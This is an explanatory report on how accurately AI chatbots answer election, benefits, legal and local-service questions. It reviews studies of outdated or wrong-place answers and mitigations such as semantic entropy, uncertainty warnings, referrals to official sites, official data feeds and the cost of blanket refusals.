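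Across 13 models, reading the current text of an amended section lowered the score by 0.25 points out of 10. The score fell by 0.79 points when the section had been repealed and the model had nothing to cite. It did not fall when an amendment had changed only the wording.

The difference is only a quarter of a point partly because the marking scheme, which Thai bar examiners use, also gives credit for reasoning, and because many amendments don't affect the case in question. Good reasoning doesn't help a voter who gets the wrong deadline. More relevant here, the models' scores for citing the correct *sections* did not reveal the problem. Akarajaradwong and colleagues also examined 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions, and none tested which version of the law a model used. Most legal tests would therefore miss the error in an answer that cites section 16-550 but gives five business days.

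A section of law keeps its number when its text changes, so both judges and voters can end up using the wrong version. Judges, who need the law as it stood on a past date, may use text that is too new, while voters, who need the current rule, may use text that is outdated.

### When a model gives another state's benefit limit

Wrong answers that match a better-known place's rule would be one sign of knowledge overshadowing. Feng (2026), in *Right Number, Wrong State?*, checked whether wrong answers about Medicaid, public health insurance for low-income Americans, matched another state's rule.

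Each state sets its own income limits for Medicaid. Feng asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for the limits for pregnant women, infants and parents in the 50 states and the District of Columbia, a total of 153 questions. Feng asked each question twice. The models could not search and could do little or no reasoning before answering.

A wrong answer may match another state's limit by coincidence, since the 51 places have only 30 to 36 distinct values for each limit. It may also be an old value from the right state. For example, Claude gave 41% of the federal poverty level as Oklahoma's limit for parents, which is Iowa's current figure but was also Oklahoma's in 2018. Feng therefore checked each wrong answer against the state's own past and alternative figures before attributing it to another state, and counted an answer only if the model gave it both times.

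| Repeated wrong answers, out of 51 places | Claude: own state's old value | Claude: another state's value | GPT: own state's old value | GPT: another state's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| Infants | 4 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Parents | 12 | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| All three | 22 | 10 | 16 | 25 |

Outdated answers were the most common error on the income limit for parents. Many states set that limit in dollars, so it changes every year as a percentage of the poverty level. Both models got only 21–28% of answers right on this limit, compared with 48–68% on the other two. Where limits change less, GPT's repeated errors were more often limits from another state. For example, it gave New York's limit for infants in New Mexico.

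This is good evidence that models attach real rules to the wrong place, although a few matches may be luck. It is weaker evidence for overshadowing. If well-learned facts were displacing others, the values a model knew best should have appeared most often as wrong answers elsewhere. Feng found no significant effect, but a test with only 35 states could easily have missed one. Feng did not test whether large states displace small ones more than the reverse.

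Without checking each state's own records, Feng would have counted 37 substitutions for Claude instead of 10, and 47 for GPT instead of 25. An election audit would probably overcount in the same way if it treated every deadline that matched another state's as a substitution, especially since so many cure periods are two, three or five days long.

### Federal, state and local services

New York City ran a chatbot called MyCity to answer questions from small businesses. In March 2024 the news site The Markup reported that the chatbot was telling them to break the law. According to the chatbot, employers could fire workers who reported harassment, and restaurants could serve cheese a rat had bitten.

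Scarce sources don't explain the first of those answers well, because many sources state that retaliation is illegal. The case is better evidence that a chatbot's official name does not make its answers authoritative.

*CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly testing local scarcity. Experts picked 576 government web pages from the United States, Canada and Australia, split equally among federal, state or provincial, and local government. The pages covered health, social protection, the economy and public safety. A model wrote 4,097 multiple-choice questions, each answerable from a single page, and two researchers checked every question. Most earlier benchmarks of government information covered only one country and one level of government, so they couldn't compare local government with higher levels.

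Ten models with web search averaged 65.6% on federal questions, 62.6% on state ones and 56.7% on local ones. Scores differed by only 4.3 points across the three countries. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 78.3%. Five volunteers with a search engine and unlimited time averaged 92.7% on a sample of the questions, so the answers could be found by searching.

Liu, Zhong and colleagues suggest that local sources are especially sparse in training text. This explanation fits the results, but they didn't count how many pages repeated each fact, and local questions might simply be harder. Individual models also differed widely from the average. Claude Haiku 4.5 did 22.5 points worse on local questions than on federal ones, while GPT-5.4 did 1.9 points better.

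Search is part of the reason. GPT-5.2 Chat searched for answers to 19% of federal questions and 81% of local ones, which may have compensated for what it hadn't learned. Haiku searched nearly every time at every level, so a failure to search can't explain its drop. It must have been worse at finding or using local pages, or have relied partly on memory even when it searched.

To find out where wrong answers came from, the researchers gave each model the original page and asked again. Per 100 wrong answers:

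- In about 35, the model had not searched, and it got the question right once it had the page.
- In about 38, it had searched but had not retrieved the page.
- In roughly 25, it had retrieved the page and still answered wrongly, although it succeeded when given the page alone.
- In 2 to 5, it failed even with the page in front of it.

So nearly three-quarters of the failures happened before the model had the right page. Some of these may belong to a later stage, because the search may have found another good page that the model then misread. Liu, Zhong and colleagues contrast search failures with gaps in what the model learned, but the two are connected, because a model that already knew a city's permit fee would not have needed to find the page.

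The experiment proposed earlier for Arizona would probably show a similar recovery, as long as the models got a page with the current deadline and not the code section.

The scores also depend on strict marking. Each question had eight options, and a model had to choose all the correct ones and no others. An answer that included only two of three required documents scored zero, even if in practice the person asking would not have been turned away because of the mistake.

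### Rare diseases

About 32% of American adults have used chatbots for health information, according to a 2026 poll that Liu, Zhong and colleagues cite. That is four times the share Pew found using them for information about the midterms.

Badhe and colleagues report the same split in medicine as in law, with models doing well on common conditions and badly on rare ones. They cite the MIMIC-RD study, in which open models failed to predict about 60% of patients' rare diseases even though the prompt included the relevant signs and symptoms.

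The 60% is hard to compare with anything in elections, because there is no matching figure for common diseases and diagnosis is a different task from looking up a rule. Even a doctor who has read plenty about a rare disease can miss it, because the same symptoms usually mean something more common. When a model favours the common disease, what it learned about that disease may be overshadowing what it learned about the rare one, or the model may be making a reasonable guess that turns out to be wrong. Telling these explanations apart would require cases where the symptoms point clearly to the rare disease.

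A disease has much the same signs in Arizona and Florida, so one good textbook can describe it for the whole country, while a page about one county's drop boxes applies only to that county. A rare disease with few sources may therefore be easier to cover than a common election procedure that thousands of offices describe separately.

Language models show another weakness on both medical and legal questions. Demir cites a study in which most of the models tested struggled to recognise that the correct answer to a medical question was missing from the options.

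### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge

A model asked a question in a small language may answer wrongly because it never learned the fact, or because it learned the fact in English and fails to use it in the other language. To tell these causes apart, a researcher has to change the language and keep the subject fixed, or do the reverse.

Badhe and colleagues describe several studies of the first kind. Many people write Indian languages in Latin letters when they send messages. One study found that models did worse on such messages than on the same languages in their own scripts, even when they seemed to interpret the request correctly. Another found that models often failed at reasoning tasks in African American Vernacular English that they reliably solved in standard English. Changing the script or dialect doesn't remove any facts from the model, so these are failures to use the facts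 it has.

The 16-point drop from English to Spanish answers about voting looks similar, since most of it came from omissions. De la Fuente and colleagues report that when questions in the same test contained false or disputed claims, about one in six Spanish answers had no links, compared with 3% of English ones. The missing links suggest, but don't prove, that the models searched less in Spanish. If so, they would have had fewer details to pass on, which may partly explain the omissions.

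Studies that compare the same subject across different places give better evidence of missing knowledge. Badhe and colleagues report that models can rank the popularity of American holidays accurately but do much worse on holidays in Sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia. The most likely reason is that people have written less about those holidays online.

Thai law combines both difficulties. Akarajaradwong and colleagues tested 33 models, and only five of the open ones could recall any Thai law without a search tool. With a search tool, 27 of the 33 improved, but six got worse. The best scored 7.78 out of 10. The poor recall could reflect the language, the small amount of text about Thai law, or both. The study does not separate these causes, but asking the same questions in English would help. If a model could state a Thai rule in English but not in Thai, it would have learned the rule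 but failed to use it in Thai.

The software that splits text into tokens also puts languages such as Amharic and Sepedi at a disadvantage, because developers mostly design it around English. It can break one word of a smaller language into many fragments, which makes patterns harder to learn from text that is already scarce.

The page test from CIVI would be a good way to measure the two problems. A researcher could ask a model about a county's rules in English and Amharic, first without the official page and then with it. If the page closed the gap between the two languages, the model had lacked information. If the gap remained, training the model to use official pages would help more than translating more of them. CIVI covers only English, even in Canada.

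### Whether elections are the easy case

De la Fuente and colleagues warn that chatbots may do worse on other civic subjects than on elections. They argue that elections are the most visible part of a democracy, so officials, nonprofits and journalists work hard to explain them. Models can draw on laws, official guidance, voter guides and news coverage. Less visible procedures get less of this attention, and even less as local newsrooms shrink, which leaves more room for mistakes and for people who plant false pages.

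Developers add to the advantage by partnering with election-information groups before big national votes. De la Fuente and colleagues point out that these partnerships help less with primaries, local elections and off-year elections.

The argument is strongest for rumours. A false story about a town's water charges is unlikely to get as much fact-checking as the best-known election fraud claims have had.

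The link between public attention and good sources is weaker for procedures, because most election coverage doesn't explain things like how to cure a ballot in La Paz County. Some subjects that get little attention also have good sources. Few people follow unemployment insurance law, for example, but experts revise a national comparison of it every year.

Existing tests can't show whether language models handle election questions better than questions about other government services. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was included in both the June 2026 election test and CIVI, gave complete answers to 64% of the English voting questions and got 63% of the questions about other government services right. These scores suggest that elections were no easier, but the tests differed in content and format. De la Fuente and colleagues picked states with new or disputed election rules and graded written answers,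 whereas CIVI used multiple choice and pages that experts had selected for their useful content. Either difference could hide better performance on elections.

To compare these subjects fairly, researchers could ask the same models, in the same format, about mail ballots, building permits, school enrolment and property tax appeals in a few dozen counties. They would also need to count how many current pages state each answer. If de la Fuente and colleagues are right, models should answer the ballot questions more accurately, and that advantage should shrink when the answers being compared appear on the same number of pages.

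### How the subjects differ

No study has measured all of these subjects on one scale, so the entries below are judgments based on the evidence in this and earlier sections. Smaller languages have their own column, although a question in Amharic, for example, can be about any of the other subjects.

| | Voting procedures | Court cases and statutes | Medicine | Benefits and local services | Smaller languages |
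|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | Often one office per detail | Many for famous cases, few for obscure ones | Many for common diseases, few for rare ones | Often one agency per detail | Few on most subjects |
| Rate of change | High, sometimes weeks before a vote | High for statutes; past decisions keep their text | Slow for most basic facts | Often yearly | As in the subject, but translations can lag |
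| Local variation | High | High for state law | Low | High | Depends on the subject |
| Ease of checking | Easy with the current official page, which can be hard to identify | Easy to check that a case exists, harder to check what it supports | Hard without training | Hard when eligibility depends on circumstances | Hard if the official page is in another language |
| Who notices an error | Often nobody until it is too late | Opposing lawyers and judges | A clinician, if the patient sees one | The agency or the applicant, often after a refusal | A reader who knows both languages |
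| Can the harm be undone? | Rarely after the deadline | Often, at some cost | Sometimes not | Often on appeal, but late | Depends on the subject |

Law looks worst in the news partly because its errors are the easiest to notice. The opposing side has a motive to look up every citation, and the judge can punish a false one. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools that let anyone search for a cited case. These tools matter because most of the decisions in Charlotin's database involve people without lawyers, who often can't afford commercial legal databases.

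Even in law, a citation is hard to check when the case it cites is real. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and had GPT-5 look for them with search tools. It caught 84% of the errors overall, but barely half of the wrong page numbers. It needed about 15 steps per excerpt, and judging from its overall score, only about four in ten of its warnings were correct.

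There is no opposing lawyer to catch a wrong answer about voting. If a voter turns up on Monday to fix a signature and finds that the deadline was Sunday, the county has no particular reason to ask where the wrong date came from. Nobody could compile an election version of Charlotin's database from such encounters, so a lack of documented cases is poor evidence that few people were harmed.

Errors about benefits can be harder still to track. Someone who is denied Medicaid can appeal. But if a chatbot gives a pregnant woman a lower income limit from another state, she may conclude that she earns too much and never apply. She then has no denial to appeal, and the mistake goes unrecorded.

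## What lowers the risk

Voters rarely catch a chatbot's mistake in time to fix it. Developers can try to detect unreliable answers before voters see them, train or instruct the model to express uncertainty, refer voters to an official site, or give the model official data to answer from.

### Asking the same question ten times

A model that is guessing often gives a different answer each time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) turned this into a test in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Their software samples several answers to one question, and a language model then compares the answers in pairs. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other, so "Sunday 8 November" and "the Sunday after the election" count as one answer. In its simplest form, the score is

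semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

where p is the share of answers in a group, ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ means adding up the results for all the groups. The score is zero when all the answers mean the same thing, and it rises as they spread over more groups.

Suppose someone samples ten answers about Arizona's deadline for fixing a mismatched signature after the 3 November 2026 election. Five mean Tuesday 10 November, three mean Sunday 8 November (the right date) and two mean Thursday 5 November. The semantic entropy is 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.2 × 1.61, or about 1.03.

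Grouping answers by meaning keeps differences in wording from raising the score. If three of the Tuesday answers said "five business days" and two gave the date, software that compared only the wording would treat them as different answers, and the score would rise to 1.37 even though the model's uncertainty about the deadline had not increased. The second model can still group the answers incorrectly if it miscounts the business days.

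The table shows the score for other invented sets of ten answers.

| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ten different dates | 2.30 | Guessing |
| Five Tuesday, three Sunday, two Thursday | 1.03 | Unsure |
| Nine Tuesday, one Sunday | 0.33 | Fairly sure |
| Ten Tuesday | 0 | Sure, but wrong |
| Ten Sunday | 0 | Sure, and right |

The last two rows have the same score. If a common rule has overshadowed the right one, the model may give the common rule every time, and more sampling won't reveal the error. Web search can cause the same problem when all ten searches return the same outdated page. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to catch arbitrary errors and don't claim that it catches consistent ones.

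The method works fairly well on the errors it was built for. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen right one about 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Without grouping answers by meaning, the figure was 69%.

Sampling several answers to the same question would probably catch some errors about voting. In the June 2026 test, de la Fuente and colleagues noticed that a model sometimes got a point right in one answer and wrong in another. But they asked each question only once per language, so their results don't measure how consistently any model gave Arizona's old deadline. I expect sampling to work better on a small county's office hours, which a model might invent differently each time, than on a deadline that many websites get wrong in the same way.

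Sampling is also expensive. At GPT-5.5's June price of $0.175 per answer, ten answers would cost $1.75, plus the cost of comparing them.

### Reading doubt from inside the model

Looking for signs of uncertainty in a model's internal state while it writes a single answer avoids most of the computation that sampling requires. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers to predict from that state whether the semantic entropy would be high. Like sampling, this method probably misses a wrong rule that the model gives every time, because the classifiers learn to predict disagreement among answers.

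In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained their classifiers on a different target, whether each name, date or citation in a long answer was supported. They used a model with web search to check and label these details. On Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, the classifiers gave an unsupported detail a higher risk score than a supported one about 90% of the time, compared with 71% for semantic entropy.

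This is closer to what a voter needs, because it can flag one doubtful date in an otherwise sound answer. In principle it could also catch a consistent error, if the model's internal state differs when it gives an unsupported detail. Arizona's deadline would still be a problem, because a checker that found the state code would label five business days as supported, and the classifier would learn to do the same. Neither study tested election rules.

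### What companies tell their models to say

Detecting uncertainty helps the voter only if the uncertainty appears in the answer. Anthropic publishes much of the system prompt for its Claude apps, so readers can track how its instructions have changed.

In 2024, Anthropic told Claude to end an answer about a very obscure subject with a reminder that it might hallucinate. The prompts defined such a subject as one where the information was "unlikely to be found more than once or twice on the internet". That threshold is very close to the one used in the singleton rate. In the more precise prompt for Claude Opus 3, Anthropic also told the model to leave the warning out if the information probably appeared online many times, even if the subject was fairly obscure.

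| Claude model | Published instruction on doubtful facts |
|---|---|
| Opus 3, Sonnet 3.5 (2024) | Warn of possible hallucination on very obscure subjects |
| Sonnet 3.7 (February 2025) | Warn on very recent subjects too, and suggest double-checking |
| Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 (2025) | No such warning; explain the knowledge cutoff, and in the later two, search or suggest searching |
| Fable 5 (2026) | Say when unsure of a recalled fact, and suggest searching |
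| Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | Also say when a specific fact is unverified, and don't guess without a basis |
| Opus 5 (9 November 2026) | Same as Fable 5, plus a special rule on doses of children's medicine |

The early version of the warning came at the end and covered the whole answer, so it didn't show voters which detail was doubtful. The Sonnet 3.7 prompt also told Claude to recommend that users double-check "without directing them towards a particular website or source". For a question about one county's ballots, the name of the office to call is probably the most useful part of a warning.

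The 2025 prompts focused on how recent a fact was. Sonnet 4.5 was instructed to be especially careful to search when someone asked about events such as elections. An instruction about the training cutoff helps with a date that changed after training, but it doesn't cover a ten-year-old county rule that appears on only one page.

Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) went further than any of the earlier prompts by requiring Claude to say so when it states a specific figure, name or fact it can't verify. If Claude has no real basis for one, it "says it doesn't know rather than guessing". The Fable 5 prompt and the November prompt for Opus 5 have no such line, so whether Claude has this instruction depends on which model the voter is using. In the Fable 5.1 prompt, Claude is also told to keep caveats brief, which still allows it to name one doubtful detail but could discourage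 a longer explanation.

Claude receives more than these prompts. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, reports that Fable 5.1 described further blocks of instructions that Anthropic hadn't published, including some on web search and citations. This is the model's own account, although it did explain a rule that Willison couldn't find in the published text.

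The prompts also don't reach everyone who uses Claude. Anthropic states that updates to them don't apply to its API, which de la Fuente and colleagues used to test Sonnet 4.6. Their results, like some of IFPG's, therefore don't show whether the instructions work. A fair test would ask one model the same voting questions with and without the instructions.

Changes in training may lower the risk more than changes in wording. Anthropic reports that hallucination was "markedly improved" in Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, though this is weak evidence about county election rules in particular.

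Both Anthropic and OpenAI have also published broader documents on how their models should behave. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty when it is relevant, and to avoid expressing more or less confidence than it has. OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to express uncertainty when it should affect what the user does, and it takes account of how much harm an error could cause. It ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst:

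1. A confident right answer
2. A hedged right answer
3. No answer
4. A hedged wrong answer
5. A confident wrong answer

Under this ranking, a wrong deadline with "please check" added is better than a wrong deadline alone, but worse than no deadline. The threshold rule for penalising wrong answers would set how sure a model must be before it answers, which the ranking doesn't specify.

### Whether people heed warnings

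Warnings can make people less likely to accept an AI's answer, but the wording matters. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people to answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with first-person phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more of the questions right. Impersonal phrases like "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant. People still relied on some wrong answers, even with the first-person warnings.

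A model's usual style can work against such warnings. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found in *What large language models know and what people think they know* that people who read a model's ordinary explanations overestimated how often its answers were right. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They overestimated less when the wording reflected the model's actual confidence.

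Neither experiment involved voting, and the participants didn't stand to lose anything. Still, the results suggest that a warning should vary with the model's confidence, because the same notice under every answer can't help a voter decide which answer to check.

### Sending voters to official sites

Referring a voter to a state election site can protect them even when the model hasn't detected its own mistake. In a test by States United, both ChatGPT and Google's AI mentioned such a site more often in answers about polling places than in other answers. ChatGPT did so in 88.2% of answers about polling places and 33.6% of the others. Before Google changed its format, its written summaries did so in 100% and 50%, respectively.

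Answers that mention a state site don't always link to it. Google's summaries linked directly to a state site in 66.7% of answers about polling places and 26.4% of other answers. ChatGPT nearly always included the link when it mentioned the site.

The models can evidently refer people reliably when they have no address to work from, but they seem to do so less often when they have something that looks like an answer, which is when a referral would let people catch an outdated deadline.

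Models also differ in how often they refer users to reliable sources. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about false or disputed claims, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 did so more than 90% of the time, while Muse Spark did so about 40% of the time. Across all six models, answers to these questions pointed to official sources 81% of the time in English and 69% in Spanish. Answers to ordinary voting questions were also less complete in Spanish.

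A company can also place a referral outside the generated text. When someone asks Claude's app about registration, polling places, election dates or ballot information, Anthropic displays a banner linking to TurboVote, a voting information service run by the nonprofit Democracy Works. The banner appears even when the model's answer omits a referral, which is why States United recommends banners to other companies.

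The banner doesn't correct the answer beside it, though. A voter who reads a deadline stated confidently may see no reason to click, and Anthropic hasn't published figures on how many people do.

### When the answer is only a list of links

Replacing written answers with links lowers the risk of invented details because it leaves little text that could be wrong. Google's AI began doing this for election questions in February 2026. Its average answer fell from about 225 words to nine, and the average number of links rose from 3.7 to 9.6.

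The lists from private browser windows still contained an average of 1.6 links to state government sites, so a voter could reach an official page but had to pick it out from about ten links without any explanation. States United therefore overstates the loss of referrals by counting it as complete. Google's summaries had mentioned a state election site in 55.6% of answers, and the lists did so in none because they had no text in which to recommend one.

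For a simple question, such as the date of the general election, the list makes the voter look up something the AI would almost certainly have got right. For Arizona's cure deadline, the list keeps the AI from stating the wrong date, but the voter still has to work out which official page is current.

It isn't clear why Google made the change. States United asked Google's AI, whose answer listed accuracy, fewer hallucinations, publishers' concerns and making AI search easier to monetise. States United uses this answer to argue that commercial pressure was partly responsible. The answer is weak evidence, because the AI may not have had information about the company's reasons and could have made up a plausible list.

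The change was also uneven, since written summaries came back on a few days in February and questions on other subjects continued to get them. In June, *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) found that Google's default search still left AI content out of election results, while Gemini and the separate AI Mode answered election questions. A voter could get a list of results or a full answer from Google, depending on where they typed the question. IFPG was able to include AI Overviews in its October test, so Google had apparently brought written summaries back for at least some voting questions.

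### Giving chatbots official data

A data feed can avoid many search failures because somebody has already found the current rule. Democracy Works compiles election information with state and local officials, monitors it for changes, and makes it available to developers through an API. For AI products that can't yet use the API, Democracy Works' *Integrating Election Data into Generative AI Tools* recommends answering election questions with a direct link to TurboVote.

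Claude has linked users to TurboVote. Anthropic had a pop-up in place for the 2024 election, according to its *U.S. elections readiness* (2024), and in April 2026 it announced the banner for the midterms. OpenAI has integrated the data into ChatGPT. Axios' *OpenAI readies cyber, misinformation defenses ahead of elections* (2026) reported the partnership on 27 May, before the integration was live. On 20 October, OpenAI announced that the integration was live across languages in the United States, with information on registration, deadlines and voting locations, and links to official sources.

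The announcement came two weeks before election day, when voters in many states could no longer register. Unless the feed had gone live well before then, it came too late for some of the questions it was meant to answer.

There are several reasons why errors could continue even after a company adds official data:

- **Access.** The integration is part of ChatGPT, and Anthropic's banner appears in Claude's app. Neither necessarily reaches people who use the same models through other companies' products.
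- **Coverage.** Civic Tech Field Guide's *openai and democracy works partnership* (2026) describes data on elections in jurisdictions of more than 5,000 people. This leaves out the local elections of many small towns, where good pages are probably scarcest. The description lists voting locations, ballot information and identification requirements, but doesn't mention cure deadlines.
- **Use.** The model still has to recognise that a question calls for the data, identify the right place and repeat the rule correctly.
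- **Duration.** Perplexity opened an election hub with Democracy Works data in November 2024, but Bernard found it inactive in June 2026, when states were holding primaries.

ChatGPT did much better than Claude in IFPG's October test, but the feed may not explain the difference. GPT-5.5 had already done much better than Sonnet 4.6 in June, before the feed existed, and IFPG may have collected some of its October answers before the integration was live. Measuring the feed's effect would require asking the same version of ChatGPT the same questions with the data switched on and off.

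A shared feed also creates a new risk, because a single mistake in a database used by several chatbots can reach all their users. The benefits probably outweigh this risk when the people who maintain the database work with election officials, but sharing makes it more important to correct mistakes quickly.

### What election offices can do about old pages

Election offices can remove some errors at their source. De la Fuente and colleagues advise them to look for outdated pages and PDFs, and for material from past elections that is still online, and to make sure that search crawlers can read the current pages. They also suggest that offices regularly ask chatbots the questions voters ask and report any mistakes to the developers. Correcting a page can help every chatbot that searches the web, while a report to one company may fix only one product.

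A county page about Arizona's cure deadline could put "3 November 2026 general election" in its title and state the deadline as "Sunday 8 November 2026". With the full date, a model doesn't have to count days, and it is clear later that the page is about a past election. After the election, the county could archive the page or mark it as out of date.

Some old text has to stay online. The Arizona Legislature can't delete the five-business-day deadline from its code section, because that rule is due to return after 2026. But it could help both people and chatbots by adding a note to the web page explaining that another law overrides the deadline until then.

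Offices could also explain the rule in their own words alongside the statute. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments suggest that varied wording would help future models learn the rule in a form they can use, though nobody has tested this on election notices. If a rumour about a notarised form is going around, offices could state that no such form exists, so that search engines can find the correction.

States United adds that offices should use plain language, consistent web addresses and structured data, which are labels that help software identify what a piece of text means. It also encourages offices to get their explanations into news coverage, since news outlets accounted for 15% of the links in its test. States United didn't test whether this advice works. Many local offices are small, so a state office could help more by providing a template than by asking each county to design its own page.

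### A poor answer and a good one

Suppose a voter in La Paz County, Arizona, asks on Thursday 5 November 2026 how long they have to fix a mail ballot whose signature didn't match. A poor answer might read:

> Your deadline is Tuesday, November 10, five business days after Election Day. You'll need to bring photo ID and a completed signature form to the recorder's office. Election rules can change, so it's best to check official sources.

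The deadline is two days too late, and the answer gives no basis for the photo ID or the form. The warning at the end doesn't help much, because it applies equally to everything in the answer. A voter who checks the state code as advised will find the same wrong deadline.

A good answer might read:

> You still have time. Arizona's deadline for fixing a mismatched signature in this election is Sunday, November 8. Some official pages still list five business days, but a temporary law overrides that in 2026. I'm not sure what time the deadline falls on Sunday. The state's notice for the July primary listed 5 p.m., and I haven't found a newer one. I suggest calling the La Paz County Recorder today to confirm the time and ask how to verify your signature. If you forgot to sign the envelope, the deadline was 7 p.m. on election day.

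This answer gives the voter the date and explains why other pages disagree. It identifies the one uncertain detail, and it gives the source of the best available figure and when that source applied. It also directs the voter to the office that checks the signatures and covers the exception that could make the rest of the answer irrelevant.

A model that found both deadlines but couldn't tell which was current could still give useful advice. It could tell the voter to act by Sunday, the earlier date, and to call the recorder on Monday if they missed it, because the later deadline might apply.

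Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) already has a rule of this kind for questions about children's doses of over-the-counter medicine. If the parent gives neither the child's age nor weight, Claude has to ask for both. It must then look up the product's label and check it against an official copy. If it can't find the label, it refers the parent to the label, a pharmacist or a doctor instead of giving a number from memory. The published prompt has no similar rule for voting procedures.

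Adapting it would be fairly simple. The model would ask for the voter's county and what was wrong with the ballot, look for an official page about this particular election, and refer the voter to the county if it found none. The page has to be specific to the election because a rule that required only an official source would let the model use Arizona's code section, which gives the wrong deadline in this case.

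### The cost of refusing

A company could avoid all these difficulties by having its chatbot decline every voting question, but that would also withhold complete answers. In the June test, 71% of English answers were complete and 12% were outdated or wrong, or about six complete answers for every potentially misleading one. At that ratio, refusing would be worthwhile only if a misleading answer did more than about six times as much harm as a complete answer did good.

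Declining to answer a question about an election deadline might lower the risk, but only if people then find the right answer elsewhere. Some would give up, and others would find the same outdated pages that led to the chatbot's errors.

Companies' measures of political bias also give them a reason to avoid refusals. Bernard notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both count declining to discuss certain political topics against a model in these measures. A developer trying to lower a model's bias score could make it more willing to answer election questions in general, including ones about deadlines it doesn't know. Measuring refusals on political topics separately from refusals on voting procedures would avoid this, since telling a voter in La Paz County to call the recorder isn't partisan.

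The good answer above leaves out only the time of the Sunday deadline, and the voter has three days to find that out. If the same voter asked at 4 p.m. on that Sunday, the model should give the 5 p.m. deadline from July, explain that it hasn't confirmed that time for November, and tell the voter to contact the recorder immediately by every method the county offers.
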